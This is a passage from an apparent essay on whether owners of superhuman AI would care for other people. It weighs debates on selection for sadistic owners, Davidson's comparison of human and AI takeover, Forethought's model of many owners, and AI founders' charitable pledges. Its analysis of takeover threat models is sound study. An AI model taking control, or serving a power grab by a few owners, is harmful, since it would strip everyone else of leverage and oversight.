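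Herd's prediction also requires the owner to reflect before he makes any irreversible mistake. Suppose that each year he has a 2 per cent chance of beginning to reflect seriously, and a 1 per cent chance of doing something that rules it out for good, such as altering his mind so that he no longer wants to change. The chance that he reflects first is about two-thirds, even if he has unlimited time. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, reflection would have to be nine times as likely each year as the irreversible mistake. A reader of the debate raised a similar objection, comparing the owner to a three-year-old whom nobody would confidently expect to grow up wise, because he gets everything he asks for and never faces a challenge he didn't request.

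Herd answered that the owner needn't become wiser. If he wants people to be well even slightly more than he wants them to suffer, he can simply tell the AI to make their lives better. This is the model of weak concern again, applied to a case where helping takes so little sacrifice that almost any positive weight on others' wellbeing is enough. cousin_it denies that the sacrifice would ever be that small, because competition between owners can use up any amount of resources. He adds that if people were good enough by nature, there would be less easily preventable homelessness now. Ending homelessness would take far more than a single order, but some billionaires could house a great many people without living any differently, so the example is some evidence against Herd's view.

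### Who would become the owner

Herd's estimates also depend on who gets control. He guesses that fewer than 1 per cent of people are plainly sadistic towards most others, but accepts that such people are overrepresented among the powerful. He puts the chance that a truly horrible person would get control at 1 to 10 per cent. Even if most people are kind, selection could turn a small risk into a large one. If 1 per cent of people are sadists, and each is 11 times as likely as anybody else to become the owner, the chance of a sadistic owner is 10 per cent. If each is 50 times as likely, the chance is about a third.

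Selection for people who break rules would probably be strongest if someone took control by force. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, suspects that the kind of person who seizes power for himself and a small group would be self-obsessed and high in "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). He also argues that whether someone takes over depends less on his long-term goals than on how strongly he feels bound to cooperate and to respect the law, property and other people's freedom. A coup would therefore tend to put someone in charge who breaks rules when it suits him. With L at zero, his respect for rules might be the main thing protecting everyone else.

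Davidson accepts part of Herd's argument. Many bad people harm others to get something, and a world leader with amazing technology would have less to gain by it. He might therefore behave better once he had secured his position. But this doesn't apply to people who harm others out of sadism or revenge. Partly for that reason, Davidson leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, though he presents this as a rough note.

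A founder whose company grows lawfully is selected differently. He has to attract investors, staff and customers, and Herd notes that people often gain power because others see them as trustworthy. Frank's theory would also predict this, though it doesn't imply that the founder's concern for these people would last once he no longer needed them.

### One owner or ten thousand

The more owners there are, the more likely it is that at least one cares a great deal about others. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to work out how many owners would be best. In its model, the owners bid at auction for the resources of space. Most are "easygoers", who want a pleasant future in our own galaxy and don't care much about the rest. A few are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing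 beings, and a few are "rivals", who want the same distant galaxies for an incompatible purpose. The bodhisattvas and rivals split those galaxies in proportion to their numbers.

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a randomly chosen sole owner has a 0.01 per cent chance of being a bodhisattva. With 100 owners, bodhisattvas would get about 1 per cent of the distant galaxies on average. With 10,000, they would get 43 per cent on average, and adding more owners can't raise this above 50 per cent.

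Having more owners also raises the chance that one of them would destroy everything, if a single owner could. If one person in a million would do so, the chance of at least one such person is 1 per cent among 10,000 owners and 63 per cent among a million. Herd prefers a single owner largely because of this danger. He thinks many owners could be safe only if there were a defence against every weapon their AIs might invent, whereas cousin_it expects defences to improve along with attacks. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one owner could do so much damage, and in its models the best number of owners is between 10,000 and a million.

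Weak concern for others could also do more good if there were more owners. Suppose each owner values a dollar spent on some common good, such as ending poverty, at a tenth of a cent of his own money. None would pay for it alone. But if 1,000 owners agree to pay a dollar each, each gets a dollar's worth of satisfaction in return, and with more than 1,000 they all gain. The owners would be playing a public goods game among themselves, and they could enforce the agreement because they can still hurt one another. Other people would benefit without having any leverage. However, the difficulties of sustaining cooperation in large groups, described earlier, would apply to the owners too.

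*The benevolence of the butcher* also imagines 10,000 owners, but predicts that they would abandon everyone else. The predictions differ because Forethought assumes the owners' motives are as varied as those of 10,000 random people, while the essay assumes owners respond mainly to incentives. Real owners would be less varied than a random sample, as Forethought acknowledges. It warns that a small group that seized power would probably be close-knit and from a similar background. Forethought's calculation is also mostly about distant galaxies. For people alive today, an easygoer who wants everyone nearby to live well might be as good an owner as a bodhisattva.

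Having other owners could also improve an owner's judgement. A sole ruler might hear only from people who depend on him and are afraid to argue. Forethought thinks that going from one owner to between ten and a hundred would bring most of the benefit of disagreement among equals, provided the owners talk to one another.

### Promises to give the money away

Some of the people best placed to own very powerful AI have already promised to share their wealth. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), tells readers not to worry even about a future that a few oligarchs control. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander jokes that the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. His serious argument is that a tenth of such a large fortune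 would be enough for everyone.

Amodei made that pledge as a student in 2010, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), long before he was rich. In January 2026, he and Anthropic's six other founders promised to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reported. An owner who kept such a promise would have an a of 4. Anthropic listed on the stock market that November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* estimated that the founders' promised shares were then worth $112 billion.

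World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that the company's listing documents describe the founders' promise as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. They will also keep control of the company through a jointly owned firm that gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders. A founder can give away 98 per cent of their shares without losing their say in how that firm votes. Yet Amodei wrote, in an essay quoted by the blog *soup of numbers and operations*, that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power".

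For people who have no other leverage, control over AI matters more than shares in AI companies. *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that giving every citizen such shares would guarantee them nothing if a handful of people decide what the AI does.

Other promises are no firmer. Altman joined the Giving Pledge in 2024, but critics complain that hardly anyone checks whether signers follow through, according to The Independent's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins Giving Pledge*. The wealth of the pledge's original American members has grown by 283 per cent in 15 years, according to a study cited in Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of urgency around AI to make new donors from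 the industry act faster.

Shares a founder has already given away don't depend on his later feelings in the same way. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI reorganized in 2025. Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. But Anthropic will own the fund, which, unlike a charitable foundation, has no legal duty to pay out a minimum each year. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* adds that the companies have not yet decided who will choose the beneficiaries.

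These promises are some evidence of concern for others, especially those the founders made before they were rich. They are weaker evidence of how an owner who didn't depend on anyone would behave. The founders still need employees, customers and governments to think well of them, so even a selfish founder would have reason to promise a lot, particularly if he could withdraw the promise later.

Even a legally binding pledge needs a court that can make the owner pay. *On owning galaxies* ridicules the assumption that property rights will survive superhuman AI and that people will be able to trade company shares for galaxies. A comment on it replies that AI might continue to follow its company's written specification, which needn't tell it to obey every order from the chief executive. A promise made now could still bind the owner later if the AI respected courts and contracts. But if it obeyed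 only him, he would keep the promise only if he wanted to, so other people would be safer with a smaller gift that he completed while they could still enforce it.
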